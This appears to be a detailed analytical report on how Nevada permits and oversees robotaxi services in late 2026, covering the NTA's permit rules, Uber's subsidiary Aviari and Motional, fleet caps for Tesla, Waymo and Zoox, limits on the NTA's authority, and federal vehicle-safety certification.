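Each May, the company reports the number of trips it arranged in Nevada during the previous year, but that report is confidential. The company also has to notify the NTA if it suspends service for more than 48 consecutive hours. Riders can get a detailed receipt for a journey.

The network company must meet all these duties. If one business runs the app and another supplies the cars, the permit holder is still responsible for both the fare estimate and the windscreen decal.

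### Taxi companies, other carriers and partnerships

Taxi companies and other carriers can run driverless vehicles too. Under section 706.88398 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the Taxicab Authority, the state agency that regulates taxis in Clark County, must authorise a taxi company to use them if the vehicles comply with chapter 482A and the taxi rules, and the company holds two permits from the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA). One is the ordinary network company permit, and the other allows the company to combine its robotaxi business with its existing one.

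*NRS 706.4759* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2021) sets nearly the same conditions for common carriers, such as limousine companies that serve the general public, and contract carriers, which work for particular customers. Under this section, the NTA itself authorises the carrier. Carriers that move only goods need neither of these permits, but their vehicles must still follow chapter 482A and the carrier rules.

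These routes therefore add requirements to the network company permit instead of replacing it. A taxi company could avoid most of them by running its robotaxis as a separate business, because NRS 706B.130(3) lets an existing carrier obtain a network company permit like any other applicant. Its robotaxis would then operate under chapter 706B alone and would not be subject to taxi fares or taxi quotas. If it combined the two operations, perhaps so that it could send a customer either a human driver or a driverless car, it would have to comply with both sets of rules.

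Taxi companies may apply for the same permit on the same terms, which weakens their argument that the state has handed the market to their competitors. It doesn't fully answer their objection, because a taxi company can get the permit for a few thousand dollars but would still need a supplier of self-driving cars, and its existing taxis would remain subject to the old limits.

A partnership could solve the supply problem. Under NRS 706B.110(4), nothing in the chapter prohibits a network company from "collaborating to provide transportation services" with anyone authorised to provide such services under chapters 706B, 706 or 706A. A robotaxi company could, for instance, work with another permit holder or an authorised taxi company.

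The mention of chapter 706A suggests that lawmakers also had ride-hailing companies in mind, but the wording is awkward. Chapter 706B defines "transportation services" as trips in fully autonomous vehicles, whereas chapter 706A concerns rides with human drivers. Under a strict reading, ride-hailing companies would gain little from the clause unless they also held a network company permit. Under a looser reading, a ride-hailing company could find passengers for a partner's robotaxis among its existing customers.

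Even under the looser reading, the clause removes an objection to working together but doesn't extend one partner's permit to the other. NRS 706B.110(1) requires every network company to hold a valid permit and makes no exception for partners. If a ride-hailing app itself connects passengers to driverless cars for compensation, its operator appears to meet the definition of a network company, regardless of any permit the cars' supplier holds.

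## Whose permit and which approvals cover Motional's cars on Uber?

Motional's driverless rides on Uber probably run under a network company permit held by Aviari Services, LLC, Uber's wholly owned subsidiary. The NTA approved Aviari's application on 20 August 2026. The link to Motional is an inference, because neither the draft order for Aviari nor the NTA's announcement of the vote mentions Motional. The paid rides with safety drivers that began in March must have had a different legal basis, since Aviari applied only in July. The best fit is a 2021 law, which Motional had argued for, that lets ride-hailing companies offer self-driving cars with an employee aboard.

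### From driverless tests to paying passengers

In November 2020, Nevada gave Motional permission to test cars without a safety driver. Motional tested several of these cars on public streets in Las Vegas in February 2021, according to Hawkins in *Motional is now testing fully autonomous vehicles in Las Vegas*.

An employee may still have been in the cars. The Nevada Independent's *Surge pricing in emergencies, monitored self-driving cars among bills affecting ride-hailing companies*, an article about a 2021 legislative hearing, describes the cars Motional was testing as of that February as having a safety engineer on board. Hawkins reported only that no safety driver was behind the steering wheel. Both accounts could be right if the engineer sat in another seat, but then the tests were not strictly driverless. The article may also refer to different cars, because it linked the testing to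 Motional's partnership with Lyft, Uber's main American rival.

Hawkins writes that the state gave Motional the "green light". This probably means that the DMV had accepted Motional's self-certification, not that officials had judged the cars safe.

The 2020 permission can't cover the Ioniq 5s on Uber today, because the DMV registers test cars one by one and Hyundai hadn't yet unveiled that model in November 2020. Motional must have filed for those cars later.

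Uber and Motional became partners in 2022. They tried food delivery in Los Angeles early that year, signed a ten-year framework agreement, and began a ride-hailing pilot in Las Vegas late in the year. Uber credits Motional with more than 130,000 "autonomous rides" in its early pilots. *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas*, by Motional's chief executive (Major, 2026), gives the same figure as a total for customer rides and deliveries across three cities. The number therefore doesn't show how many passengers Motional carried in Nevada, and neither source gives a separate count of trips without a safety driver.

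Motional halted its commercial rides in 2024, the year in which Aptiv ended its funding. The cause was money, not a regulator's order.

In late 2025, Motional started a supervised ride service in Las Vegas for its own employees. If the employees rode free, the service did not need an NTA permit, because the network company permit covers rides "for compensation". Major took what she calls a driverless ride in Las Vegas that December. By 2 February 2026, Motional was running cars there in driverless mode, but not for the public.

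Motional therefore presumably had its DMV paperwork for driverless operation, at least for testing, in place ten months before the public launch, and could have run an empty car in Las Vegas in February. Someone also needed permission from the NTA before Uber could sell rides in that car.

### Paid rides with a safety driver, March to December

When the service opened to Uber customers on 13 March 2026, each car had a "vehicle operator" behind the wheel watching the road. Uber's announcement does not mention a permit. Uber says in it that the cars meet all of its Autonomous Safety Guidelines, but those are the company's conditions for its partners and do not affect whether a ride is legal in Nevada.

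On its own, chapter 706B would have required a network company permit for these rides, because a Level 4 car counts as fully autonomous even with a safety driver. Aviari filed its application 119 days after the service began. But the current ride-hailing law, chapter 706A of the Nevada Revised Statutes (*Transportation Network Companies*), contains an exception to that requirement. Since 2021 that chapter has covered some self-driving cars as well as cars with human drivers.

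The exception solved a problem for companies like Motional. Under chapter 706A, a "driver" is a natural person who operates a car and has an agreement with a ride-hailing company. Motional is a company and puts its employees in its own cars, so it couldn't be a driver. It also didn't fit well under chapter 706B, which lawmakers wrote in 2017 for a business built on fully autonomous cars. Sam Wempe of Motional told a Senate committee in 2021 that the technology was becoming fully autonomous gradually, not in a single step as people had expected, and that some situations might require a person in the car for years.

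Senator Dallas Harris, a Las Vegas Democrat, sponsored the bill, and Motional executives presented it with her. Nobody testified for it, against it or as a neutral party. LegiScan's *NV SB288* (2021) dates its passage to 11 June 2021. It created three new legal roles, which the final text of the Nevada Legislature's *SB288* (2021) defines:

- A *monitored autonomous vehicle* is a self-driving car with a monitor physically present whenever it operates.
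- The *monitor* is an employee who is there to ensure that the car operates safely and obeys traffic law.
- The *provider* is the company that owns and operates the car, employs the monitor and receives passengers through a ride-hailing company.

A ride-hailing company with an ordinary permit may connect passengers to such a provider and charge the fare on the provider's behalf. The publicly known details of the March service closely match these rules.

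| Requirement in chapter 706A | Motional's service from March |
|---|---|
| The ride-hailing company holds an NTA permit | Uber already needed one for its rides with human drivers |
| The provider owns and operates the car | Motional told lawmakers in 2021 that it owned and operated its cars |
| The two have an agreement, and the provider pays the ride-hailing company a fee | They signed a framework agreement in 2022; Uber's announcement mentions no fee |
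| The provider's employee is in the car at all times | A vehicle operator sat behind the wheel |
| The car has at least four doors and is designed for no more than eight people | The Ioniq 5 meets both conditions |

No public statement by Uber, Motional or the NTA confirms that the companies relied on these rules, so this too is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Motional had asked for the law to fit its business, and there is no sign that it has its own network company permit, which would be the alternative. The 2022 pilot could have used the same rules, which were then a year old.

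The two chapters overlap. Chapter 706B requires a permit from any company that connects paying passengers to a fully autonomous vehicle, with no exception for cars with monitors. Chapter 706A resolves most of the conflict. NRS 706A.075(3) exempts a company that holds a network company permit, and the fully autonomous vehicles it operates, from the monitored-vehicle rules. Lawmakers would hardly have needed that exemption if those rules could never apply to fully autonomous vehicles. The 2021 rules are also later and more specific, and courts tend to prefer such rules when two statutes conflict.

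Chapter 706A's definition of a monitor requires only that the employee be physically present in the vehicle, so it doesn't matter which seat the employee occupies. According to the Nevada Independent, the bill called for a trained safety engineer able to take control in an emergency, but the definition in force includes neither requirement. Motional could therefore have moved its employee to the passenger seat and kept the same legal basis, as long as its DMV filing covered running without a human operator at the controls. It lost that basis only when there was no longer an employee in the car.

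The monitored-vehicle rules also bar a ride-hailing company such as Uber from controlling, directing or managing the provider or its vehicles, except as the law or a written contract allows. The provider is liable for damage in the same way as a human driver on the app would be. At the 2021 hearing, Senator Keith Pickard worried about a "litigation nightmare" if a safety engineer took over and then crashed. Motional's Abe Ghabra replied that the company was responsible for its cars regardless of which employee was inside.

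Uber did have one direct duty towards the cars, which was to inspect them, or have them inspected, before their first passenger trip and every year after that. Chapter 706A lists about 20 parts to check, including the brakes, tyres, horn, seat belts and mirrors. The same list applies to a human driver's car. It includes the muffler and exhaust, which an electric Ioniq 5 doesn't have, but not the sensors and computers that drive the car.

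### Aviari's application and approval

Aviari filed its application on 10 July 2026, and the NTA published the notice three days later under docket 26-07015. Aviari asked to use up to 1,000 fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County in its first 12 months, including for trips to and from Harry Reid International Airport and Henderson Executive Airport. Hartung, the NTA's chairman, rejected the taxi companies' objections, and the commissioners then approved the application unanimously.

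Uber could have applied in its own name. NRS 706A.077 confirms that a ride-hailing company may also obtain a network company permit and offer driverless rides under it. Neither company has publicly explained why a subsidiary applied instead, but this arrangement keeps the duties under the two permits in separate companies.

The NTA's papers for its August meeting include a draft order for Aviari. It would authorise passenger service in fully autonomous vehicles "within Clark County, Nevada, within the Operational Design Domain", cap the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and assign the permit the number AVNC 004. The draft doesn't describe that domain, so readers can't tell from it which streets the cars may use, how fast they may go or what weather should stop them.

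The draft contains only five findings, which record the filing, the NTA's jurisdiction, the separate legal framework for network companies, and Aviari's promises to submit its rates and to announce when its app is ready. None concerns the cars, their driving system or the company that makes them. According to the agenda, staff had finished their investigation, but the papers on Aviari's application include no staff report.

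Under the draft, Aviari must avoid material changes in the conditions the NTA relied on when it determined the company's "operational or financial fitness", and must report any that occur. But the draft records no such determination, and Hartung had described a narrower review when he rejected the objections. The phrase also appears in Waymo's draft and may be standard wording from the NTA's orders for other carriers.

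The taxi companies appear unable to ask the NTA to reconsider. Under a notice at the end of the draft, any party may do so within 15 days of receiving the order, but Hartung had refused to make the companies parties.

### Conditions in the August orders

The drafts for Waymo and Aviari share most of their conditions. The Nevada Transportation Authority's announcement after the vote, which also covers Tesla, includes several conditions that are in neither draft, so the final orders probably differ from the drafts.

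| Condition | When it applies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Report material changes in the company's fitness to operate | Before the permit | Drafts |
| File an affidavit for each car about its inspection, with a confidential attachment | Before the permit | Drafts; the announcement mentions inspection papers generally |
| File an annual inspection report for each car | Before the permit | Drafts |
| Submit rates | Before public rides | Drafts and announcement |
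| Provide the required insurance | Before the permit | Aviari's draft and announcement |
| Tell the NTA when the customer app is ready for review | Before paid rides | Drafts and announcement |
| Pay any outstanding fees | Before the permit | Drafts |
| Give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact | Not specified | Announcement |
| Start service within 120 days | After the permit | Announcement |
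| Report crashes and keep inspection, maintenance and repair records | During service | Announcement |
| Get the NTA's approval before changing the operational design domain, geofence or operating parameters | After approval | Announcement |

A geofence is the digital boundary that a robotaxi may not cross. The last condition gives the NTA some control over how a service expands, even though Hartung's order on the taxi companies' objections names the DMV, not the NTA, as the agency that may impose requirements on automated driving technology. For instance, if the approved geofence ended at Sahara Avenue, the company would have to return to the NTA before sending cars further north. Serving the airport also requires permission from Clark County's Department of Aviation, although the airport lies within the area the NTA approved.

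The app review is one of the few checks in which NTA staff examine the product itself. They compare the app with the NTA's rules, including those on fares, fare estimates and access for disabled riders. The review covers how the company treats its customers and does not assess the cars' driving.

If the NTA issued the order on the day of the vote, Aviari has until 18 December 2026, 120 days later, to meet the conditions for a permit. If it misses that deadline, the deputy commissioner may cancel the order and dismiss the application. Aviari would have a further 120 days to start service, so it could carry its first passenger as late as mid-April 2027, almost eight months after the vote.

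Motional launched on day 104. The timing is consistent with a company that received its approval in August, spent the autumn working to meet its conditions and began service shortly before the first deadline. But no public record confirms that the deputy commissioner issued Aviari's permit or shows when he did.

### Aviari's permit, Motional's or both?

The 2021 rules can't cover the rides that began on 2 December because the cars have no monitor in them. The rides therefore require a network company permit, and Uber appears to be the partner that needs it. The Nevada Revised Statutes require the permit from the entity that connects a passenger to the car, and Motional's passengers find, order and pay for the ride through Uber.

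The permit holder doesn't have to build or own the cars either. According to the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Issuance and scope of permit* (2021), the permit lets a company use an app or other digital means to connect passengers to "a fully autonomous vehicle", without specifying whose. Uber doesn't develop its own driving system, so Aviari could hardly use 1,000 autonomous vehicles without buying or borrowing another company's technology.

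Uber's actions also support this reading. Uber would have had little reason to create a subsidiary, pay a $60,000 application fee and take on new duties if its ordinary ride-hailing permit were enough for driverless rides. It applied four months after announcing that Motional's service would become driverless by the end of the year.

The case that Motional has its own permit is weaker, though the August records don't rule it out. The Nevada Transportation Authority's public notices for 2026, up to 17 August, list network company applications only from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari. Zoox isn't listed either, though it was charging for rides in August. It presumably applied in an earlier year, and Motional could have done the same.

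If the NTA numbers its permits in order, Motional probably had none in August. The drafts number Waymo's permit AVNC 003 and Aviari's 004. Tesla came just before Waymo on the agenda, so it probably received 002. That leaves one earlier number, which more likely went to Zoox than to Motional because Zoox was already selling rides.

Motional could have obtained a permit since. Aviari went from filing to approval in 41 days, so an application from Motional in September or October could have succeeded before December. Chapter 706B allows both companies to hold permits, and the heading of the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Permit required for companies* (2019) indicates that network companies may collaborate with certain others to provide transport. But a second permit would cost Motional an application fee and an annual assessment, and it is hard to see what Motional would gain while Uber remains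 its only source of passengers.

In a third possible arrangement, Motional alone holds the network company permit, and Uber relies on its ride-hailing permit and the collaboration clause. The clause would have to be read broadly to allow this, and Aviari's application would be unexplained unless Uber wanted Aviari for other partners. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that another partner, Zoox, joined Uber's app in Las Vegas in November 2026, a month before Motional's cars went driverless. Uber may have needed Aviari's permit for Zoox's rides too, or it may have relied on Zoox's own permit.

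News reports of the launch don't show which of the three arrangements applies. Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, writes that Motional "now serves Uber customers", which would fairly describe any of them.

Aviari's application is more likely to contain the answer, because it has to describe the technology Aviari will use. But Aviari asked the NTA to keep parts of it confidential, so the public copy may omit the names of its suppliers. When a limousine operators' association demanded Tesla's full application in August, NTA Commissioner Louis Csoka found that every redaction was proper and refused.

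The affidavits would be stronger evidence, since Aviari must file one for every car it puts into service. An affidavit for a Motional Ioniq 5 would show that the car runs under Aviari's permit and counts towards Aviari's limit of 1,000 cars, along with any other partner's cars on the same permit.

A passenger could also check the car, which must display the network company's name or logo. Aviari's name on the door would be good evidence that the ride runs under Aviari's permit. A logo would be harder to interpret, because the cars may also carry Uber's and Motional's branding for commercial reasons.

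Motional developed the driving system, so it is the most natural party to state to the DMV that the car can stop safely without a driver, regardless of who holds the NTA permit. Aviari's permit depends on that statement because a network company may not connect a passenger to a car that doesn't comply with chapter 482A.

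## How does the state set fleet sizes and operating limits?

The NTA has mostly set fleet caps by accepting the number each company asked for. On 20 August 2026 it approved up to 5,000 cars for Tesla and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari, as requested. It has controlled where the cars may drive more tightly. An earlier interim permit barred Tesla from carrying passengers on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. Nevada law leaves rules on self-driving technology to the DMV, so the NTA may lack the power to set some of these operating limits.

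### The decisions, company by company

Zoox came first and has held NTA permission since 2025, initially for 65 vehicles and free rides only, according to *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026). In July 2026 the NTA raised the cap to 100 vehicles and allowed fares, and Zoox began charging on 10 August.

The free-rides condition is odd, because a company doesn't need a network company permit until it carries passengers for compensation. The most likely reason is federal vehicle standards. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and the company started charging only after NHTSA exempted it from several of those standards. The NTA may have issued the permit early and withheld the right to charge while Zoox waited for the exemption.

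Tesla filed its application on 3 June 2026. Nine days later, it asked for permission to start on a small scale while the NTA considered the full request. Commissioner Louis Csoka, acting alone, agreed on 25 June, ten days before the deadline for protests. The interim permit followed on 27 July, according to the NTA's papers for its August meeting.

| Company | Decision | Days from public notice | Fleet cap | Main limits |
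|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Permit, 2025 | Not reported | 65 | Free rides only |
| Zoox | Amendment, July 2026 | Not reported | 100 | Paid rides allowed |
| Tesla | Interim order, 25 June 2026 | 20 | 10 | Strip corridor; no roads with speed limits above 45 mph; human supervision |
| Tesla | Approval, 20 August 2026 | 76 | 5,000 | Clark County, within the operational design domain |
| Waymo | Approval, 20 August 2026 | 65 | 1,000 | Same as Tesla's approval |
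| Aviari | Approval, 20 August 2026 | 38 | 1,000 | Same as Tesla's approval |

The NTA decided all three cases at one meeting, so the waiting times are a poor measure of how closely it examined each company. Its previous general session was apparently on 9 July, when the protest period for Tesla had only just closed, the one for Waymo had a week left, and Aviari was still a day from filing.

### Tesla's ten cars

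The 5,000 cars Tesla asked for and the ten in the NTA's interim order apply to different requests. Tesla itself asked for "limited operations" while it waited for final approval, and the order stated that it neither limited nor guaranteed that approval. The order does not show whether Tesla or Csoka chose the number ten.

The interim terms were much more detailed than anything in the August drafts:

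- Tesla could carry passengers only in the Strip corridor, inside a geofence that NTA staff had approved. Staff had five working days to answer each request.
- It could not carry passengers on roads with a posted limit above 45 mph.
- It had to mark each car as a robotaxi and tell riders before they got in that the car was driverless.
- Rides needed "appropriate human supervision" in line with SAE standards.
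- Tesla had five working days to report any crash, security incident or data interruption, and any car that became stuck on a road for any length of time.
- It could not pick up passengers within a quarter of a mile of the airport without the airport's permission.

Csoka's order allowed ten cars in passenger service "at any one time", which would have let Tesla rotate cars from a larger fleet, but the permit capped the whole fleet at ten.

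The supervision term is the hardest to interpret. The order required supervision only where SAE standards require it, without naming a standard. J3016, the best known, doesn't require anyone to supervise a Level 4 car. The order also required Tesla to tell riders that the car was driverless, which suggests that no employee had to sit inside. Remote staff who watch the fleet and help when a car gets stuck would probably have been enough. Gioino, however, reads the term as a step back from Austin, where Tesla has offered some rides without a safety monitor in the car since January.

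The August vote casts doubt on Gioino's further suggestion that the NTA used Zoox's gradual expansion as a template for Tesla. The NTA multiplied Tesla's cap by 500 only 24 days after issuing the interim permit, and on 19 August Tesla's rides still had no announced start date. If the ten cars were a trial, the commissioners had little or no passenger service to judge. Tesla's draft order for the August meeting mentions the interim authority but contains no finding on how the cars had performed.

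The August draft lacks most of the special terms, including the 45 mph rule, the Strip boundary and the supervision requirement. It also doesn't require Tesla to submit its current operational design domain before getting a permit, as the interim order did. Instead, it adds a review of the customer app, which the interim order had left out.

It is unclear from the August draft whether Tesla could keep carrying passengers after the August vote. Its interim authority lasted while its application was pending. If the vote ended that period, Tesla had to stop carrying passengers until it met the new conditions. If the application stays pending until Tesla receives the full permit, it could continue with ten cars.

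### Why 5,000 and 1,000?

The approved figures match those in the Nevada Transportation Authority's notices for Tesla and Waymo. They also match the upper limits of the authority's fee bands. Tesla, Waymo and Aviari each asked for the top of a band, perhaps to get the largest fleet allowed for the fee. Zoox's current cap of 100 is the top of the lowest band.

The caps are therefore weak evidence of how many robotaxis will appear. In August, Zoox was running about 50 vehicles on the Strip, half its limit. Tesla was spending $3.1 million to convert a 37,000-square-foot building in the southwest of the valley, which is too small to be a base for 5,000 cars. If Motional's December fleet runs under Aviari's permit, it would use only a small part of that permit's allowance.

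The draft orders contain no reason for any of the three figures, no estimate of demand, and no analysis of traffic or kerb space. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla gets Nevada approval for up to 5,000 Robotaxis*, reports that the August session lasted four hours. The agenda had more than 80 items, many about tow trucks and limousines, and allowed the commissioners to vote on the three robotaxi applications together.

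The NTA would have struggled to justify smaller fleets. Chapter 706B has no test of public need, and the NTA must issue a permit to an applicant that qualifies. Taxi companies asked NTA chairman Vaughn Hartung to add the applications together, but he refused, writing in his order on Waymo that Tesla's request in a separate case was no basis for judging Waymo's. On his reading, the NTA never has to consider whether the combined fleets are too large. Including Zoox's, the approved fleets now total up to 7,100 vehicles, about twice the 3,530 taxis authorised in Clark County.

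The caps may not be permanent. The Nevada Transportation Authority announced them as limits for the first 12 months after each company gets its permit, and the local television station KTNV reported the same. The draft orders, however, give no end date for the caps. If the final orders kept that wording, a company would still have to ask for more cars after the first year. If they followed the announcement instead, it's unclear what limit would apply after that year.

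### Objections to Tesla's and Waymo's fleets

Tesla's request drew the widest opposition. The taxi companies that later objected to Aviari petitioned to join the case on 2 July. They cited press reports that Tesla had only about 20 cars carrying passengers without a safety monitor in Austin, Dallas and Houston combined. They also cited a federal investigation into whether Tesla's system detects when glare or fog obscures its cameras' view. The companies argued that Tesla, with that record, should have to prove that Las Vegas needs 5,000 of its cars.

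Some of the petition's numbers were imprecise. It described 5,000 cars as almost twice the size of the authorised taxi fleet, but the ratio is about 1.4. The petitioners' broader argument doesn't depend on that ratio. They argue that Nevada limits taxis because too many vehicles can worsen service and congestion, and that a robotaxi takes up as much road as a cab.

Csoka rejected the petition on 13 August, partly on procedural grounds. The companies had not served it on Tesla or labelled it a protest, and there was no hearing for them to join. He also found that they had not identified anything missing from the application or any requirement Tesla had failed to meet. He described fleet requirements as standard "compliance items" for staff to handle after approval. This barely addresses the question of scale, because staff check each car's inspection papers and the fares, but the draft conditions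 do not require them to assess whether 5,000 is a sensible fleet size.

An association of limousine operators filed its own protest 16 days late, and Csoka rejected that too. The association also objected to Tesla's request that the NTA keep marked pages confidential forever, including its pricing and its initial plan for Nevada. The plan would probably show how many cars Tesla would actually start with and where they would run. On 10 August the association appealed to the full NTA and asked it to rule on the redactions before the vote. The draft order for Tesla records the appeal but no decision on it.

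Taxi companies made a similar complaint about Waymo, which had redacted its intended operating areas. Waymo replied that it had removed only narrow passages to protect its technology and business plans. Hartung accepted the redactions, so the NTA approves operating areas that the public may not be able to see in the application.

Two residents raised the effect on jobs. One asked for a study of what 5,000 robotaxis would do to drivers' earnings. The other wanted Tesla to disclose its crashes per million miles and how often humans had to intervene. Neither request could have blocked a permit under Hartung's reading of chapter 706B. The regional office of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a national charity, supported autonomous vehicles because they could reduce drink-driving, but stayed neutral on which technologies the state should approve.

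### Does the NTA have the power to limit where the cars drive?

NRS 706B.080(2) bars the NTA from adopting regulations on matters covered by chapter 482A, and NRS 482A.110(1) lets only the DMV make rules on the technology. But the NTA approves each company's operating area, and in Tesla's interim permit it also used speed limits to restrict which roads the cars could use.

The NTA could argue that these are ordinary conditions on a transport business. A carrier's licence often specifies where it may work and with how many vehicles. At the August meeting, one limousine company applied for no more than four vehicles, a removal firm for two, and a new ride-hailing company for up to 100 drivers in its first 24 months. A robotaxi company's fleet cap and service area look similar. The conditions are also part of individual orders, whereas NRS 706B.080(2) restricts regulations, which are general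 rules. Finally, each applicant has to describe the service it will offer, and the NTA could argue that it merely holds the company to that description, as it does with filed fares.

That argument has weaknesses. The limousine and removal cases arise under chapter 706, which the NTA may not apply to robotaxi companies. The distinction between an order and a regulation is also open to question, because the NTA's announcement requires all three companies to get approval before they change their operating limits. A condition that applies to every approved company works much like a general rule, and a court might not let an agency do through its permits what it can't do by regulation.

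The opposing argument starts with the term "operational design domain". The NTA's interim order for Tesla takes the definition from chapter 482A, which NRS 706B.080(2) puts outside the NTA's rule-making. Because the domain includes weather and speed, controlling it comes close to controlling the technology. Tesla's interim permit went further by requiring NTA approval for changes to the system's mapping.

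The permit cites NRS 482A.100 for that requirement, but that section concerns the DMV's limited power to make regulations and doesn't mention approvals by the NTA. If the NTA has the power to approve a new map, that power must come from another source.

When Hartung rejected the taxi companies' objections to Aviari on 14 August, he said the NTA could not weigh the safety record of other companies' systems because the DMV has authority over the technology. Six days later, the NTA approved permits under which it would decide whether a company may change its operating parameters. It is hard to see how the NTA could decide that without considering what the system can safely do.

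Some of the conditions could be valid even if others are not. The fleet caps are the easiest to defend, because the fee schedule depends on the number of vehicles and chapter 482A doesn't limit that number. A county boundary is also a normal business term. A geofence is defensible if it marks where a company may sell rides. The 45 mph rule is more doubtful, since its most obvious purpose is to keep the system away from faster traffic. Approval of the design domain is the hardest to defend, because the domain is a feature of the vehicle rather than of the sale of the ride.

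If Motional improved its software so that its cars could drive in heavier rain, the operational design domain would change even though the streets, fares and fleet stayed the same. Under the condition in the NTA's announcement, the permit holder would need approval before using the new capability. The NTA would have to evaluate a technical change or approve it without evaluating it. A request to add a new district would be much more like the requests the NTA handles for other carriers.

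If a court struck down the technical limits, the DMV couldn't replace them, because it may not add its own requirements. The companies would still have to obey traffic law and stay within the conditions their systems can handle, but no state agency would have clear power to tell a robotaxi company to start on slower roads. Kristopher Sanchez, who heads the department that includes the NTA, said after the August vote that he supported its commitment to review the rules and adjust them where appropriate. The NTA could clarify its procedures by regulation, but it would need the legislature to give it authority over the technology.

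Nobody appears to have contested the limits on these grounds, at least up to the August vote. The taxi companies wanted the NTA to do more, so they had no reason to argue that it had gone too far. Tesla did not respond to the petitions against it before Csoka ruled. Waymo even supported a broad role for the NTA, arguing in its response that the NTA and the DMV already had oversight of its safety certifications, so the taxi companies had nothing to add.

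The permit holders are the ones with reason to challenge the conditions, which have been little burden to them so far. They got the fleets they asked for within 11 weeks of public notice. The conditions could become more of a burden if the NTA refuses to let a permit holder operate on faster roads or in a new part of the valley.

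## Who checks that the cars are safe enough to run without a driver?

Motional itself decides whether its cars are safe enough to run without a driver. Neither federal nor Nevada law requires the government to test how the cars drive. Before the launch, the German testing company TÜV SÜD assessed Motional's safety argument at Motional's request, and Uber reviewed it before letting the cars onto its app. Uber could have kept the cars off the app, but it says it does not verify the evidence its partners rely on.

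| Check | What it examined | Who did it, and who paid | What the public can see | Could it have stopped the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal certification | The vehicle and its equipment | The manufacturer, at its own cost | The label on the car | Yes for a car that failed a vehicle standard, but not for poor driving |
| Motional's safety case | The company, the car and its driving | Motional, at its own cost | Summaries | Yes, by a decision of Motional's own managers |
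| TÜV SÜD's assessment | How Motional builds its safety case, and the structure and evidence of that case | TÜV SÜD, presumably paid by Motional as its client | Motional's summary of the findings | No |
| Uber's review | Motional's account of its safety work | Uber's own safety team | Uber's guidelines | Yes, by refusing to list the cars |

### What the federal label covers

NRS 482A.080(1) requires autonomous vehicles in Nevada to carry the manufacturer's label certifying that they meet federal safety standards. According to Motional's web page *Safety Drives Us*, Hyundai builds the Ioniq 5 robotaxi on a dedicated assembly line in Singapore and fits the sensors at the factory. The certification should therefore cover the finished robotaxi as well as the ordinary Ioniq 5 it is based on.

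The standards cover the vehicle itself. A brake standard, for instance, deals with how well the car stops once braking begins, but not with whether Motional's software recognises a pedestrian stepping off a kerb on the Strip and brakes in time. This division made sense for most of the history of the car, because the manufacturer was responsible for the vehicle and the state licensed the driver. In a robotaxi the software does the driving, and there is no federal driving test for software.

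NHTSA's main power over driving software is to investigate suspected defects and seek recalls once cars are on the road. It had no approval decision to make before 2 December.

### Why Zoox needed an exemption and Motional did not

Many of the federal standards assume that a car has manual controls, such as a brake pedal that the driver presses. Zoox's vehicle has no pedals or steering wheel, so Zoox could not certify that it complied and needed NHTSA to exempt it from the standards its design could not meet. The Ioniq 5 has a steering wheel and pedals, so it can meet the standards as they are, even though nobody uses those controls on a driverless trip.

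As a result, Motional's more conventional car got less federal attention before its launch than Zoox's did, although both companies' software does the same job. Motional's cars needed only the manufacturer's label, while Zoox had to get a decision from NHTSA.

The unused controls also create a problem, because a passenger could grab the wheel. Motional says its system ignores such inputs unless it can validate them. The system displays a warning, stops the car and alerts remote staff, who can send a field team or call the police.

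Tesla has taken a third route with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or exterior mirrors, by certifying the car itself instead of applying for an exemption. In September 2026, the same week Tesla opened Cybercab rides in Austin, NHTSA began investigating how the company could certify such a car. Tesla got an extension until 30 October to answer, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) reported that there was no further news of the case as of 3 December. Meanwhile, Tesla started Cybercab rides in Dallas and scheduled a launch in Miami for 10 December. Self-certification lets a manufacturer put a disputed vehicle on the road before resolving the dispute with the regulator.

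### NHTSA's rules on automated driving in December 2026

NHTSA is rewriting the standards that hinder vehicles without manual controls. It has proposed changes to six and plans more. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told a recent agency workshop that he hoped to issue final rules soon, IT之家 reports. Until then, the existing rules apply. One proposal would let manufacturers fit a turquoise lamp that shows when a vehicle is driving itself, and would let the vehicle control its own turn signals and hazard lights.

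The brake pedal requirement is also still in force. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, had only proposed removing it, though the headline of Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) could suggest it was already gone. These changes matter a great deal to Zoox and Tesla but would make little difference to a converted production car like Motional's.

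NHTSA has made less progress on rules for how the cars drive. In July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Department of Transportation has also urged developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances. A vehicle that can't deal safely with first responders "is a danger to the general public", the department warned, as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. A developer that ignored this request would not be breaking a driving standard, because none exists yet.

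NHTSA is developing the first such standard through a project called ASCEND, together with an industry consortium of SAE International. The test would put an automated car through a set of traffic scenarios, using many movable vehicles and pedestrians to recreate complicated situations. NHTSA has already run pilot tests of intersection scenarios with several companies but has not named them, so it is unclear whether Motional took part. The agency plans to seek public comment on how to assess these systems, so a binding test is unlikely soon. Nam reports that Hyundai's chair, Chung Euisun, told reporters the group would need to "excel" in such evaluations.

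Guidance on automated vehicles may come sooner. Morrison said that a draft was well advanced and that NHTSA could publish parts of it shortly. NHTSA has also opened a web page for the exemptions it grants to automated vehicles, which should make cases like Zoox's easier to follow.

Wider federal policy favours growth. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes a plan to move automated vehicles from limited to broader deployment. The summary line of the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists safety first, then cutting red tape and unleashing innovation.

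### Motional's argument that its cars are safe

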